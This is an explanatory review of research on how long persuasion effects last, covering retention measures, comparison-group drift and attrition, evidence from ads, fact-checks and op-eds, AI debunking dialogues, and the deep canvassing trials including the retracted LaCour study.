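# How long attitude change lasts after persuasive conversations with people and with language models

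## What it means for a change of mind to last, and how it is measured

Persuasion experiments measure how much a message or conversation changes what people think, and most of the change they record fades within days or weeks. The effects of a few kinds of conversation seem to last longer. One is deep canvassing, a doorstep or phone conversation of about ten minutes or more in which the canvasser listens without judging and both people share personal experiences. Another is the debunking dialogue, in which a language model uses evidence to answer a person's own reasons for a false belief. Durability hardly seems to matter for debate, a proposed way of overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, because the judge needs to stay persuaded only until the verdict.

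An attitude is a person's evaluation of a policy, a group, a candidate or an act. A belief is the degree to which a person holds a claim to be true. Researchers usually measure both on a scale from 0 to 100, where each step is a percentage point. The persuasive effect of a conversation is the difference in average attitude (or belief) between people randomly assigned to it and people assigned to a comparison. For example, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a stance on British policy. Some then had a text chat with an AI that argued for the stance, while others had a chat about a neutral topic. When the researchers asked again, the first group averaged 12.9 points higher than the second.

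Retention is the share of that effect still present later on:

retention = persuasive effect at follow-up ÷ persuasive effect straight after the conversation

Both terms in the formula are differences between groups, and most confusion about lasting persuasion comes from forgetting this.

### The design of a follow-up study

A full study consists of a baseline survey, random assignment, the conversation, a second survey straight afterwards, and a follow-up survey days or months later.

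People differ from one another far more than a ten-minute conversation will move them, and adjusting for each person's baseline answers removes much of that variation from the comparison. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) shows that the sample a study needs is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people's baseline and later answers. In the paper's canvassing data, ρ was about 0.5 for a single question, which reduces the required sample by a quarter, and about 0.9 for an index of several questions, which reduces it by about four fifths. Researchers also use the baseline to check that the two groups started out alike, as EGAP's guide for experimenters, *10 Things to Know About Survey Design*, recommends.

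Random assignment keeps people from choosing which group they are in. Without it, those who had the conversation would be people who like such conversations, and they may already have been moving towards the canvasser's view.

Researchers must also decide what the comparison group should do in the meantime. In door-to-door studies, leaving this group alone is a poor choice because most people on a canvasser's list never open the door. Suppose a conversation moves people by 5 points and canvassers reach one in five. The average effect over the whole list is 1 point, and Broockman and colleagues calculate that a study would need some 80,000 survey responses to detect it, against 3,200 if everyone on the list could have the conversation. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a placebo conversation on an unrelated subject, such as recycling. Canvassers knock on the comparison group's doors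 too and note who answers before starting the placebo conversation. Researchers can then compare only the people who opened the door in each group. The comparison is fair if the same sort of person answers in both groups, the placebo conversation doesn't change the attitude being studied, and the same sort of person later drops out of both groups.

In online studies, nearly everyone who starts has the conversation, so the placebo is used instead to isolate the effect of persuasion. Both groups spend a few minutes typing to a machine, but it tries to persuade only one of them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had one of their comparison groups discuss with a language model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

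Calculating retention requires a survey straight after the conversation, because the effect measured then is the denominator. Online experimenters can collect this measurement easily, since the chat takes place in the middle of a survey, but canvassing studies often lack it. In an experiment on abortion attitudes that Broockman and colleagues report, the first survey came a week after the canvass and the second at five weeks, so they would have missed any change that faded in the first week. A canvassing effect that holds steady from week one to week five is therefore weaker evidence of lasting change than an online effect with full retention, even if the two look alike on a chart.

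At follow-up, the researchers ask the same people in both groups the same questions. People may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would make an effect look more durable than it is. Broockman and colleagues suggest bringing in new respondents or staggering the interviews at random. They also observe that many studies with repeated surveys find rapid decay anyway, so memory cannot always be keeping people's answers the same.

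### When the comparison group moves

Here is an invented experiment on support for some policy, with group averages on the 0–100 scale.

| | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 40 | 52 | 52 |
| Placebo conversation | 40 | 40 | 46 |
| Persuasive effect | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The people who had the persuasive conversation have not changed their attitudes in the month since it ended, but the effect has halved because the comparison group drifted upwards (perhaps the policy received good news coverage). Retention is therefore 6 ÷ 12, or 50 percent. Reporting that the people who had the conversation showed no change after a month would be true, but would leave out this decline. Half of the change the conversation produced would have happened without it, but later.

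Conversely, if bad news had pulled both groups down by 6 points, to 46 and 34, the persuaded group would have lost half its gain, but retention would still have been 100 percent.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern close to the table's in real data. It reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which a language model tried to correct people's misconceptions about psychology while a comparison group had a neutral chat. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconceptions was 36.55 points lower in the corrected group than in the comparison group. Over two months that gap shrank by 15.78 points. Belief rebounded by 6.01 points in the corrected group and fell by 9.77 in the comparison group, which had received no correction. About 62 percent of the apparent fading therefore came from change in the comparison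 group.

That percentage is uncertain because one in five members of the neutral group did not respond after two months. If those people believed their misconceptions 20 or 30 points more strongly than the statistical model estimated, the percentage would fall to 49 or 39. Even so, a before-and-after comparison of the persuaded group alone cannot show how much of the effect is left.

### "Still significant" and "no significant decay"

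Researchers call an effect statistically significant when a difference that large would rarely occur by chance if the true effect were zero. A significant effect at follow-up has therefore probably not vanished, but it may have lost most of its size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports effects after one month that were significant at the one-in-a-thousand level but only 36 to 42 percent as large as the original.

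The opposite mistake is to assume that an effect has disappeared because it is not statistically significant. Corbett and Tangen also compared their dialogue with a textbook-style passage. Among people who answered every survey, the dialogue's advantage was 8.67 points at first and 8.11 points two months later. They described the later difference as no longer statistically reliable, which was correct for the test they ran, but the estimate had barely changed.

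Claims of "no significant decay" need the most care, because a small study will easily produce them. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured how ready 400 people were to accept that they might be wrong. The effect of a reflective chat with an AI was 0.187 on the study's scale both immediately afterward and fourteen days later, for a reported retention of 1.02. But the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two effects runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with the effect having shrunk or grown by about half in two weeks.

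To show that an attitude change did not fade, researchers would need to set in advance the largest loss they would consider trivial, then show that the whole interval around the estimated loss lies within that limit. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues require one before treating a difference as zero. Few claims of durability include such a test, probably because it requires a large sample.

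### Two ways of estimating what is left

The most direct estimate compares the groups at follow-up exactly as the researchers assigned them, including people who hardly took part in the chat or dismissed it. Because assignment was random, any systematic difference between the groups at follow-up is due to the conversation, provided that dropouts have not upset the balance. The drawback is low statistical power. Both the effect and the sample are smaller by follow-up, so a study can easily miss a real remaining effect.

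Several recent studies therefore report a second number, the persistence coefficient, which describes how strongly a person's immediate change predicts that person's answer at follow-up. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, set it out as a regression. Let t0, t1 and t2 be one person's answers before the conversation, straight after it and at follow-up. Then fit

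(t2 − t0) = b0 + b1 × (t1 − t0) + b2 × t0

and read off b1. If everyone kept the whole of their immediate change, b1 would be 1, and if the immediate change had no bearing on the later answer, b1 would be 0. In simulations across 400 combinations of settings, Lin and colleagues found a significant coefficient in 85 percent of them, while the plain comparison of groups at follow-up was significant in 41 percent. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) adopts the approach for the same reason, its greater power.

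The method that provides this power also makes b1 harder to interpret causally, because researchers can randomise who gets the conversation but not who changes their mind during it. b1 compares people who changed a lot with people who changed a little, in both groups together. Costello and colleagues write that the coefficient is "not a causal effect per se", because anything that moves a person's second and third answers, but not the first, will affect it. They think such influences are unlikely when only minutes separate the first two answers.

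That defence deals with outside events but does less about measurement error, which can produce a sizeable coefficient even when nobody has been persuaded. Suppose each person has a fixed attitude, and each answer equals that attitude plus a random error. Someone whose first answer was too low will tend to answer higher the second time and at follow-up, because both later answers centre on the true value. The regression then counts the first rise as change and the second as persistence. If r is the correlation between any two answers from the same person, b1 is r ÷ (1 + r), which is 0.33 when r is 0.5 and 0.47 when r is 0.9. Controlling for the first answer does not fix this, because that answer contains the error. The simulations by Lin and colleagues do not reveal the problem because they include no such error in the first two answers, so every simulated person's immediate change is an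 effect of the treatment.

Costello and colleagues ran both analyses on the same people, which makes the gap between them easy to see. They had tried to reduce belief in conspiracy theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and about a month later 872 of the believers answered questions about a different event, a shooting at a church in Michigan. People from the debunking group were 0.46 points less conspiratorial than the rest, with an interval from 3.30 points less to 2.37 points more: no detectable effect. The persistence coefficient was 12 percent, and significant. Nor did it differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that change during a debunking chat carried over any better than change during a chat about pets. (Since the later questions concerned another event, neither figure is retention in the strict sense.)

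A persistence coefficient of 0.3 and a retention of 30 percent are thus different findings, even when a paper describes both as the share of the effect that survived. The difference between the groups as originally assigned is better evidence that a conversation had a lasting effect. The coefficient is a useful supplement when that difference is too noisy to interpret, but it should not replace the group comparison.

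### Dropouts and polite answers

Every follow-up loses people. If both groups lose the same number and the same kinds, the study gets less precise and its results apply only to the sort of person who comes back, but the comparison stays fair. Differential attrition, in which different numbers or kinds of people drop out of the two groups, can make the comparison unfair. Broockman and colleagues imagine phone calls in favour of Hillary Clinton that annoy Trump supporters so much that they refuse the later survey. Those who remain in the called group will look more favourable to Clinton even if the calls changed no one's mind.

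People can start dropping out of a study before the conversation is over. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, on the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, 32 people quit the debunking group, compared with 3 in the pets group and none in the group that read a list of facts. The debunking group was about twice the size of each of the others, which explains only a little of the difference. The researchers first assumed that the chat would not have changed the views of the people who left, and used their old answers as their new ones. They then calculated Lee bounds, a method that trims the group that kept more of its members until both groups have lost the same proportion. They did this once by removing the highest scorers and once by removing the lowest, which gave the two ends of the range in which the effect could lie. The range excluded zero for every effect they had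 reported as significant, although some ranges included zero once sampling error was added.

Effects are smaller at follow-up, so even a modest loss of participants can make them doubtful. A month after the Kirk experiment, the debunking group also scored 3.33 points lower on belief in conspiracies generally, which was just significant (p = .044). Return rates were close, at 85.7 percent in the debunking group and 81.6 percent in the others. But when the team gave extra weight to returning participants who resembled those who hadn't returned, the difference shrank to 2.34 points and was no longer significant (p = .16).

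A demand effect occurs when people change their answers to please the researcher without changing their minds. The follow-up design may invite this, since people who answer a baseline survey full of questions about abortion, and then find a stranger at the door who wants to discuss abortion, can guess that the two are connected. EGAP counts this as an argument against baseline surveys. Broockman and colleagues address the problem by making the survey and the conversation look unrelated. In the abortion experiment, the survey came from the University of California, Berkeley, and most of its questions had nothing to do with abortion, while the canvassers introduced themselves as volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center. Broockman and Kalla had used this kind of design before, in their Miami experiment on prejudice against transgender people.

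The abortion canvass had no effect. The estimates were near zero and ruled out gains larger than about 0.05 standard deviations, half of what researchers conventionally call small. It is reassuring that three surveys and a visit did not produce an effect by themselves, because the canvassed group should have shifted if voters had guessed the study's purpose and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But this is one null result on one topic, and people may feel more pressure to be agreeable about some subjects than others.

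Studies of chats with language models have less protection against polite answers at the start, because participants answer the key question moments after the conversation, in the same survey. Costello and colleagues point to earlier work that found little sign of demand effects in anonymous online experiments, and they doubt that anyone would remember after a month or two which answer the researchers seemed to want. If some participants do answer out of politeness, this will mostly inflate the immediate effect and make retention look lower than it is. For example, if 3 of the 12 points measured straight after a chat are politeness and 6 real points remain a month later, measured retention is 50 percent, but true retention is 6 out of 9, or 67 percent.

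## How quickly ordinary persuasion fades

Most political persuasion, such as advertisements, mail, door-knocking, fact-checks and opinion pieces, is less personal than a conversation about someone's own beliefs. Researchers have tracked the effects of all of these over time, which gives a baseline for judging whether the effects of deep canvassing or a debunking dialogue last unusually long.

### Television advertising

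In January 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, let political scientists randomise when and how heavily his television ads ran. *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes the main ad as a series of landscapes and everyday scenes over which Perry said he was proud to be a Texan. The ads ran for three weeks in 20 media markets (areas served by the same television stations), and the researchers randomised the start date in 18 of them. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues ran the experiment and reported it in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). They had pollsters interview about 1,000 registered voters a day, with a follow-up about a month after the ads ended.

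The ads started at different times in different places, so the researchers could separate the effect of the current week's ads from the effect of the previous week's. Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the ads aired. The effect the following week was −0.17 points, so on these figures none of the gain remained a week later.

The second estimate is less precise than it looks. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), a review of campaign persuasion that includes the Texas experiment, gives it an interval from −2.95 to 2.61 points. The review puts the immediate effect at 5.44 points, so nearly half of it could have lasted the week.

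The Texas experiment compared whole weeks, so it could not show how fast the effect fell within a week. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated the decay in days, though without an experiment. The paper used a survey that telephoned a new sample of Americans each day in the last two months of the 2000 presidential campaign, about 12,000 people in all. It matched each person to the ads that had run in their media market over the previous six weeks and tested how well the imbalance between Bush and Gore ads predicted their preference. Ads from the day of the interview had 38 times as much impact per viewing as ads from the preceding 42 days. If the effects of advertising lasted, an imbalance three weeks before the interview would have predicted preferences about as well as one on the same day.

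Campaigns choose where to advertise, so other campaign activity in the same places could produce a similar pattern. Hill and colleagues adjusted for media market and week, and looked separately at the 7 percent of people who watched no television news. The ads had no detectable effect on this group, as one would expect if television, rather than canvassers or local events, produced the main result.

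The half-life of an effect is the time it takes to shrink to half its original size. Hill and colleagues put it at about four days for the 2000 race, but the answer depends heavily on the curve they fitted. An exponential curve, which loses the same proportion every day, gave a half-life of 11 days. A power curve, which falls steeply and then flattens, gave two. A power curve can take the form

share remaining after t days = (1 + t)^(−d)

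With d at 0.62, the value Hill and colleagues estimated, about 28 percent of the effect remains after a week and 10 percent after six weeks. An exponential curve with a half-life of 11 days leaves 64 percent after a week and 7 percent after six. The two curves give similar estimates for the end of the campaign but very different ones for the first week. Curves that drop steeply at first fitted the data slightly better. One of these, the Weibull curve, showed 80 percent of the effect gone after three days, which suggests that the half-life was shorter than the headline figure of four days.

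The effects of ads faded even faster in lower-level races. Hill and colleagues matched ads to 3,002 people surveyed during the 2006 campaigns for governor, Senate and House in five states. They found a half-life of one to two days and little sign of any effect after about five days. Few of these campaigns had advertised heavily early on, so the data provide little evidence about longer periods. But the immediate effects were larger than in the presidential race. A candidate who ran two ads a day against an opponent's one gained about 2.5 points from that day's ads, compared with half a point in the presidential race.

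A steady stream of messages can hold opinion in place even when each one fades quickly, because the small effects that remain add up. If a presidential candidate kept up that two-to-one advantage for six weeks, Hill and colleagues' model implies a gain of 2.9 points on election day. About half of that gain would come from ads in the first five weeks, even though very little of any single early ad's effect would be left by election day. An experiment that tests one message will not measure this accumulation.

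Short-lived effects also changed votes. Using county election returns from 2000, Hill and colleagues found that ads aired the day before the election had about 28 times as much impact per viewing as earlier ads. An effect with a half-life of a few days lasts long enough to influence a decision made the next day.

According to Hill and colleagues' review, most laboratory studies of persuasion in the 1960s and 1970s found that opinion change disappeared within days or weeks. Researchers then tried to make it last by repeating the message, having people write out their reactions to it, telling them that their peers found it convincing, or delivering it in a gruff and stern voice. These methods often worked, but few of them resemble seeing an ad between two programmes. The effects of some news fade more slowly than those of ads. Reports of American casualties reduced support for the Iraq War,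 and this effect had a half-life of about 30 days, according to Hill and colleagues' reading of another team's chart.

### Campaign contact, early and late

Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in American elections, then added nine studies of their own with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. In the existing experiments, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.55.

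Working America's canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most, then explained the candidates' records on it. Voters in the comparison group had a placebo conversation. Across the four randomised experiments that measured support within two months of the 2016 election, the pooled effect was about a quarter of a point away from the candidates Working America supported, with a margin of error of about two points. The same organisation had moved voters by about 11 points in a 2015 primary, so poor canvassing alone does not explain the result.

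Most of these late messages had no effect even at the start, so they provide little evidence about decay. Early contact is more informative. When campaigns reached voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the effect straight away, the average effect was 2.13 points, although the interval just includes zero (−0.20 to 4.45). In experiments that measured the effect of early contact later, the average was −0.59 points. Dividing one average by the other would not give a valid estimate of retention, because only two of the studies contribute to both.

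Kalla and Broockman also give four cases in which the same experiment supplies both measurements.

| Early message | Effect straight after, in points | Effect nearer to or after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 |

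None of the later effects is statistically significant, and the simple average falls from 5.0 points to 0.2.

The table probably exaggerates the fall. All four cases began with a significant effect, and choosing cases this way tends to select ones where chance inflated the first measurement. (The Ohio canvassers' conversations about the presidential race, which had no immediate effect, are not among the four.) Chance will not usually inflate the second measurement too, so some apparent decay would occur even if the true effects held steady. But this is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The later average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even a steady true effect of 3 points would be hard to reconcile with it.

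It is less clear how the comparison group changed. In three of the four cases, researchers tested the same kind of message again close to the election and found no significant effect, even immediately afterward. Kalla and Broockman think that by then voters have heard the arguments elsewhere and fall back on their party. If so, part of the decay may come from the comparison group catching up, as in the invented example in the previous section, and part from persuaded voters returning to their party. Researchers cannot tell from the differences between groups how much each contributed.

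The 11-point effect came from the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where party labels couldn't help voters choose between candidates. Canvassers visited about six weeks before the vote, and the first survey came a week later. In the last week of the campaign, the estimate was still nine points, about four fifths of the original. That much persistence would be remarkable for an ordinary campaign conversation, but the later estimate was not significant (p = .19), and its confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to 23 points. This is weak evidence that the effect lasted, though it is a reason not to assume that the results from general elections apply to all canvassing.

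### Fact-checks

One might expect corrections to last longer than campaign messages, because a fact-check targets a belief about a particular claim, and the claim's truth does not depend on a voter's party the way their vote often does.

The best-known evidence that the effects of fact-checks last has recently become weaker. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023) ran eight experiments with 17,629 people during the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign and later surveyed them again. They reported that 66 percent of a fact-check's effect on belief remained after one week and 50 percent after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, a list of eighteen corrections, lowers these figures to 48.9 and 34.3 percent.

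The one-week effect is smaller than the article reported but still clearly detectable. The claim that effects remain detectable after more than two weeks is no longer supported, because the effect at that point is not distinguishable from zero and the interval around the 34.3 percent estimate runs from −7 to 76 percent.

Two mistakes caused this. The percentages in the article's main text came from an earlier draft and had not been recomputed for the final analysis. The statistical support for the longer-term claim came from a single cell in an appendix table, and the code for that cell used people's answers from the second survey instead of the third. With the right answers, the result was no longer statistically significant. The unadjusted estimate in a neighbouring table was already 39 percent, with an interval that included zero.

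The researchers followed six issues for more than two weeks. The effect was still distinguishable from zero for only one of them, a correction of a claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children, and it had hardly faded. *Errata for Conceptual Replication* concludes that this correction survived and the others did not. The claim about the others is too strong, because an interval that reaches 76 percent means that most of the average effect may have survived. The experiments no longer support persistence beyond two weeks, but they don't establish that the effects vanished.

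Another entry concerns the effect of fact-checks on people's attitudes towards the politicians and institutions involved. The effect was 0.80 points, but a coding error had made it look like less than a quarter of a point. Even so, the fact-checks moved beliefs about thirteen times as much as attitudes. Someone can accept and remember a correction while barely changing their opinion of the politician it concerns.

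Fact-checks about COVID-19 had less lasting effects. Researchers in the United States and Great Britain gave people four articles debunking false claims, such as that antibiotics cure the disease or that it is a Chinese bioweapon, while a comparison group read four unrelated articles. Belief in the claims immediately fell by about 30 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Britain. By the next survey, weeks later, the effect was no longer significant in either country. This null result is more informative than most because the researchers also calculated how large an effect their data could have missed. That effect is about a quarter the size of the immediate one in the United States and about a third in Britain. Some people read the same fact-checks again in the later survey, and their belief in the claims fell again. Having read the fact-checks before did not make them significantly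 more or less effective the second time.

### Arguments that lasted for weeks

Newspaper op-eds are the clearest counterexample to rapid decay. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested five op-eds in two experiments, one with the public and one with elites. Reading an op-ed moved people by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or about 8 points on a 0–100 scale, and the effects lasted at least a month. Attitudes on subjects the op-eds did not discuss barely changed, so readers had not just become more agreeable or shifted their politics in general.

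The samples were not representative of the public, and people who receive an op-ed in a survey may read it more carefully than they otherwise would. Two of the three authors worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Still, the op-eds had an effect a month later, even though nobody listened to the readers or answered their objections. Finding an effect four weeks after a dialogue therefore does not by itself show that the change lasted because it came from a dialogue.

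A more recent experiment found lasting effects on a subject where one might expect attitudes to revert quickly. Just before the 2024 American election, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) randomly assigned 871 Republicans to a treatment about the integrity of elections or to general political information. The treatment raised trust in elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of study, and the effects persisted two weeks later. By then Donald Trump had won, which probably raised trust in both groups. If his win raised trust more among people who had trusted elections less beforehand, it would have narrowed the gap between the groups, and the remaining gap would understate how much of the treatment's effect had lasted. Two weeks is still a short time, and it is about when the evidence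 from the 2020 fact-checks becomes too uncertain to use.

### The baseline

The table gives approximate retention for each kind of message.

| Message | Time since message | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Television ads, Texas 2006 | 1 week | About 0%, but possibly up to half |
| Television ads, presidential race 2000 | 6 weeks | 5–10% |
| Television ads, lower-level races 2006 | 5 days | Little or none |
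| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race 2016 | About 2 months | About 0%, very uncertain |
| Canvassing, Philadelphia primary 2015 | About 5 weeks | About 80%, but not significant |
| Political fact-checks 2020 | 1 week | 49% |
| Political fact-checks 2020 | More than 2 weeks | 34%, interval −7 to 76% |
| COVID-19 fact-checks | Weeks | Not significant; at most about a quarter (US) or a third (Britain) |
| Newspaper op-eds | 1 month | Effect still present |

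The rows are not a ranking of methods, because the percentages do not all start from the same point. An ad's effect is largest on the day it airs, but the first measurement in Philadelphia came a week after the canvass. The percentages are also averages, so retention of 50 percent could mean that everyone kept half of their change, or that half the people kept all of it and the rest kept none.

The table contains almost no data on what happens after two months. The American COVID-19 study surveyed people again seven months after its last fact-checks and found no consistent sign that the effects had lasted, but such long follow-ups are rare. Deep canvassing looks exceptional partly because researchers have tracked its effects for months, while few have tracked the effects of an op-ed or a fact-check for as long.

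## Deep canvassing: doorstep conversations that reduced prejudice for months

Deep canvassers spend most of the conversation asking voters questions and exchanging stories with them, whereas ordinary canvassers give reasons to support a candidate or a law and move on. Deep canvassers usually want to change attitudes towards a group the voter does not belong to (an outgroup), such as transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. Researchers have detected the effects of these conversations after three months in one trial and after more than four in another, well beyond the period covered by the evidence on advertisements and fact-checks.

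### The conversation

In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) describe how a canvasser contacts a voter unannounced, at the door or by phone, and asks what the voter thinks about a policy that affects an outgroup and what considerations the voter sees on each side.

The canvasser listens to the answer without criticising it, even if it is hostile to the group, and shows interest in how the voter came to think that way. The idea is that people defend their opinions less when they don't feel accused or manipulated.

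The canvasser and the voter then exchange stories. In conversations about immigration, canvassers talked about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked the voter to describe a time someone showed them compassion when they really needed it. The organisations had tried out different prompts for about six weeks beforehand. They dropped one that asked when the voter had shown compassion to somebody else, because canvassers felt it did less to help voters understand what immigrants go through. In conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different.

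The canvasser next encourages the voter to connect that memory with the outgroup's situation, a technique psychologists call analogic perspective-taking. A voter who remembers classmates mocking her accent, for example, might say that transgender people must often feel the same way. Canvassers try to get voters to draw this conclusion themselves and say it aloud.

Arguments come late in the conversation. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions and gives their own reasons for supporting the policy, then asks whether the conversation has changed the voter's mind, and why.

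### The retracted study

The first famous evidence that such conversations have lasting effects came from a study that *Science* retracted less than six months after publishing it. LaCour and Green (2014), in *When contact changes minds*, described a randomised trial in which 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers talked to voters about same-sex marriage, and reported results for 972 voters. The paper claimed that gay and straight canvassers were equally persuasive at first, but that voters who had talked to a straight canvasser returned to their old views within weeks, while those who had talked to a gay canvasser did not.

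Researchers trying to replicate the study noticed problems with its data. In May 2015, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow showed in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* that the voters' baseline answers were statistically indistinguishable from those in a national survey. The answers also changed unusually little from one survey to the next, and the changes looked like random noise that followed a perfect bell curve. Real respondents' answers change less regularly, because people misread questions, favour round numbers and sometimes change their minds completely. Broockman and colleagues concluded that the data probably did not come from the surveys the original study described.

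These irregularities matter to the claim of persistence because if someone creates follow-up answers by adding a little noise to earlier ones, any effect in the earlier answers will appear to last indefinitely.

Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, and the journal did so on 28 May 2015. LaCour did not agree to the retraction (Retraction Watch, *Science retracts troubled gay canvassing study against LaCour's objections*, 2015). The notice gave three reasons: the paper misrepresented the payments to survey respondents, it made false statements about its sponsors, and LaCour could not produce the original data (McNutt, *Editorial retraction*, 2015). LaCour admitted that the $793,000 in research grants he had claimed did not exist (Bartlett, *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour*, 2015).

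The retraction left the claim without evidence but did not disprove it. The Los Angeles LGBT Center, the canvassing organisation in the retracted study, soon took part in a real test.

### The Miami experiment

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County, Florida, banned discrimination against transgender people in housing, employment and public accommodations. Volunteers and staff from the Los Angeles LGBT Center and SAVE, a South Florida LGBT organisation, feared a backlash, so they went door to door to talk to voters. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) measured the effects of these conversations.

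The researchers recruited voters by post for a series of online university opinion surveys that appeared unrelated to the canvassing. Each survey had dozens of questions, only a few of them about transgender people. They then randomly assigned households to either the deep canvassing conversation or a placebo conversation about recycling, and followed up with everyone who came to the door in either group.

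| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Registered voters invited | 68,378 |
| Completed the baseline survey | 1,825 |
| Assigned to the conversation | 913 |
| Assigned to the placebo | 912 |
| Came to the door, both groups | 501 |
| Answered the survey after 3 days | 429 |
| After 3 weeks | 399 |
| After 6 weeks | 401 |
| After 3 months | 385 |

The 56 canvassers, 15 of whom were transgender, followed roughly the steps above. They also explained what "transgender" meant, told voters that they might have to vote on repealing the law, and showed them a video with arguments from both sides.

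The conversations made people feel about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", which runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The treated group was also more accepting on an index that combined several questions about transgender people. This difference was significant at the 1 percent level in all four surveys, including the one at three months.

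The main test of the index gives a t statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 4.03, so the 95 percent interval extends about half the size of the effect in either direction. If the thermometer result were equally precise, its interval would run from about 5 to 15 points. The actual interval is probably wider, because a single question is usually less precise than an index.

Canvassers had lasting effects whether or not they were transgender. The retracted paper, by contrast, claimed that lasting change required a canvasser from the group concerned.

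#### Support for the law

The results are weaker for support for a law protecting transgender people than for feelings towards them. Three days and three weeks after the conversations, support for the law did not differ between the treatment and placebo groups. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender" and so could not connect the question with their feelings about transgender people. They recorded this suspicion in a public analysis plan before the six-week survey. From that survey on, they included a definition in the question, and a difference between the groups appeared.

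The researchers also tested whether the effect would survive attack ads. In the six-week survey, they asked about the law, showed each person one of three ads from real campaigns against similar laws, and then asked again.

The table converts the paper's seven-step scale into points from 0 to 100 and derives the intervals from its t statistics.

| When asked about the law | Effect, in points | Approximate 95% interval |
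|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, before the ad | 6.0 | 1 to 11 |
| Six weeks, straight after the ad | 6.7 | −1 to 14 |
| Three months | 5.0 | 0 to 10 |

The ad reduced support in both groups but left the gap between them about the same. By three months, support in both groups had returned to its level before the ad, so the ad's effect had faded while the conversation's seemed to remain. Broockman and Kalla describe the last two effects as significant, but they used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction and so make significance easier to reach. Neither effect is quite significant by the usual two-tailed test. The estimates suggest that the effect on support for the law lasted, but they are too imprecise to establish that it did.

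The study also cannot show what happened to support for the law in the first six weeks, because the wording changed. Respondents who did not know the word were, in effect, answering a different question in the two earlier surveys.

#### How much one trial can show

The evidence for an effect at three months comes from 385 people in two groups. All of them had completed the baseline survey, which only one in 37 invited voters did, and they may differ from those who ignored the invitation letter. Broockman and Kalla measured nothing after three months, so nobody knows how much longer the effect lasted.

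The first survey came three days after the conversation, so the study can't show how much of any immediate change lasted. The change measured at that point did not obviously shrink over the next three months, but the comparison is approximate because slightly different people answered each survey and the index weighted its questions slightly differently each time.

The experiment also tested the conversation only as a whole. Broockman and Kalla designed the conversation around perspective-taking but acknowledged that they could not be certain perspective-taking produced the effect. Voters had also received a definition, a video and ten minutes of friendly attention.

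### Stories compared with arguments

The next three experiments, which Kalla and Broockman report in their 2019 paper, were larger and began to test parts of the conversation separately. They involved 230 canvassers in seven parts of the United States, and none of the seven partner organisations had run such conversations before.

#### Unauthorised immigrants

In the first experiment, three organisations canvassed voters in central Tennessee and in Fresno and Orange County, California, between August and October 2018. They assigned voters to one of three conversations, the first of which was the full deep canvass. The second kept the arguments and the corrections of misconceptions but left out the exchange of stories, which made it similar to an ordinary political canvass. The third, a placebo, was a chat of about a minute on another subject. Canvassers reached 2,374 people, and 1,384 of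 them answered the last survey, an average of four and a half months later.

Kalla and Broockman give effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.08 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

| Effect of the full conversation | After about a week | After a month | After 3–6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for policies that help immigrants | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
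| Reduction in prejudice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the last effect on prejudice (p < .08). On average, people in the placebo group strongly supported 29 percent of the policies, and people in the full-conversation group strongly supported 33 percent.

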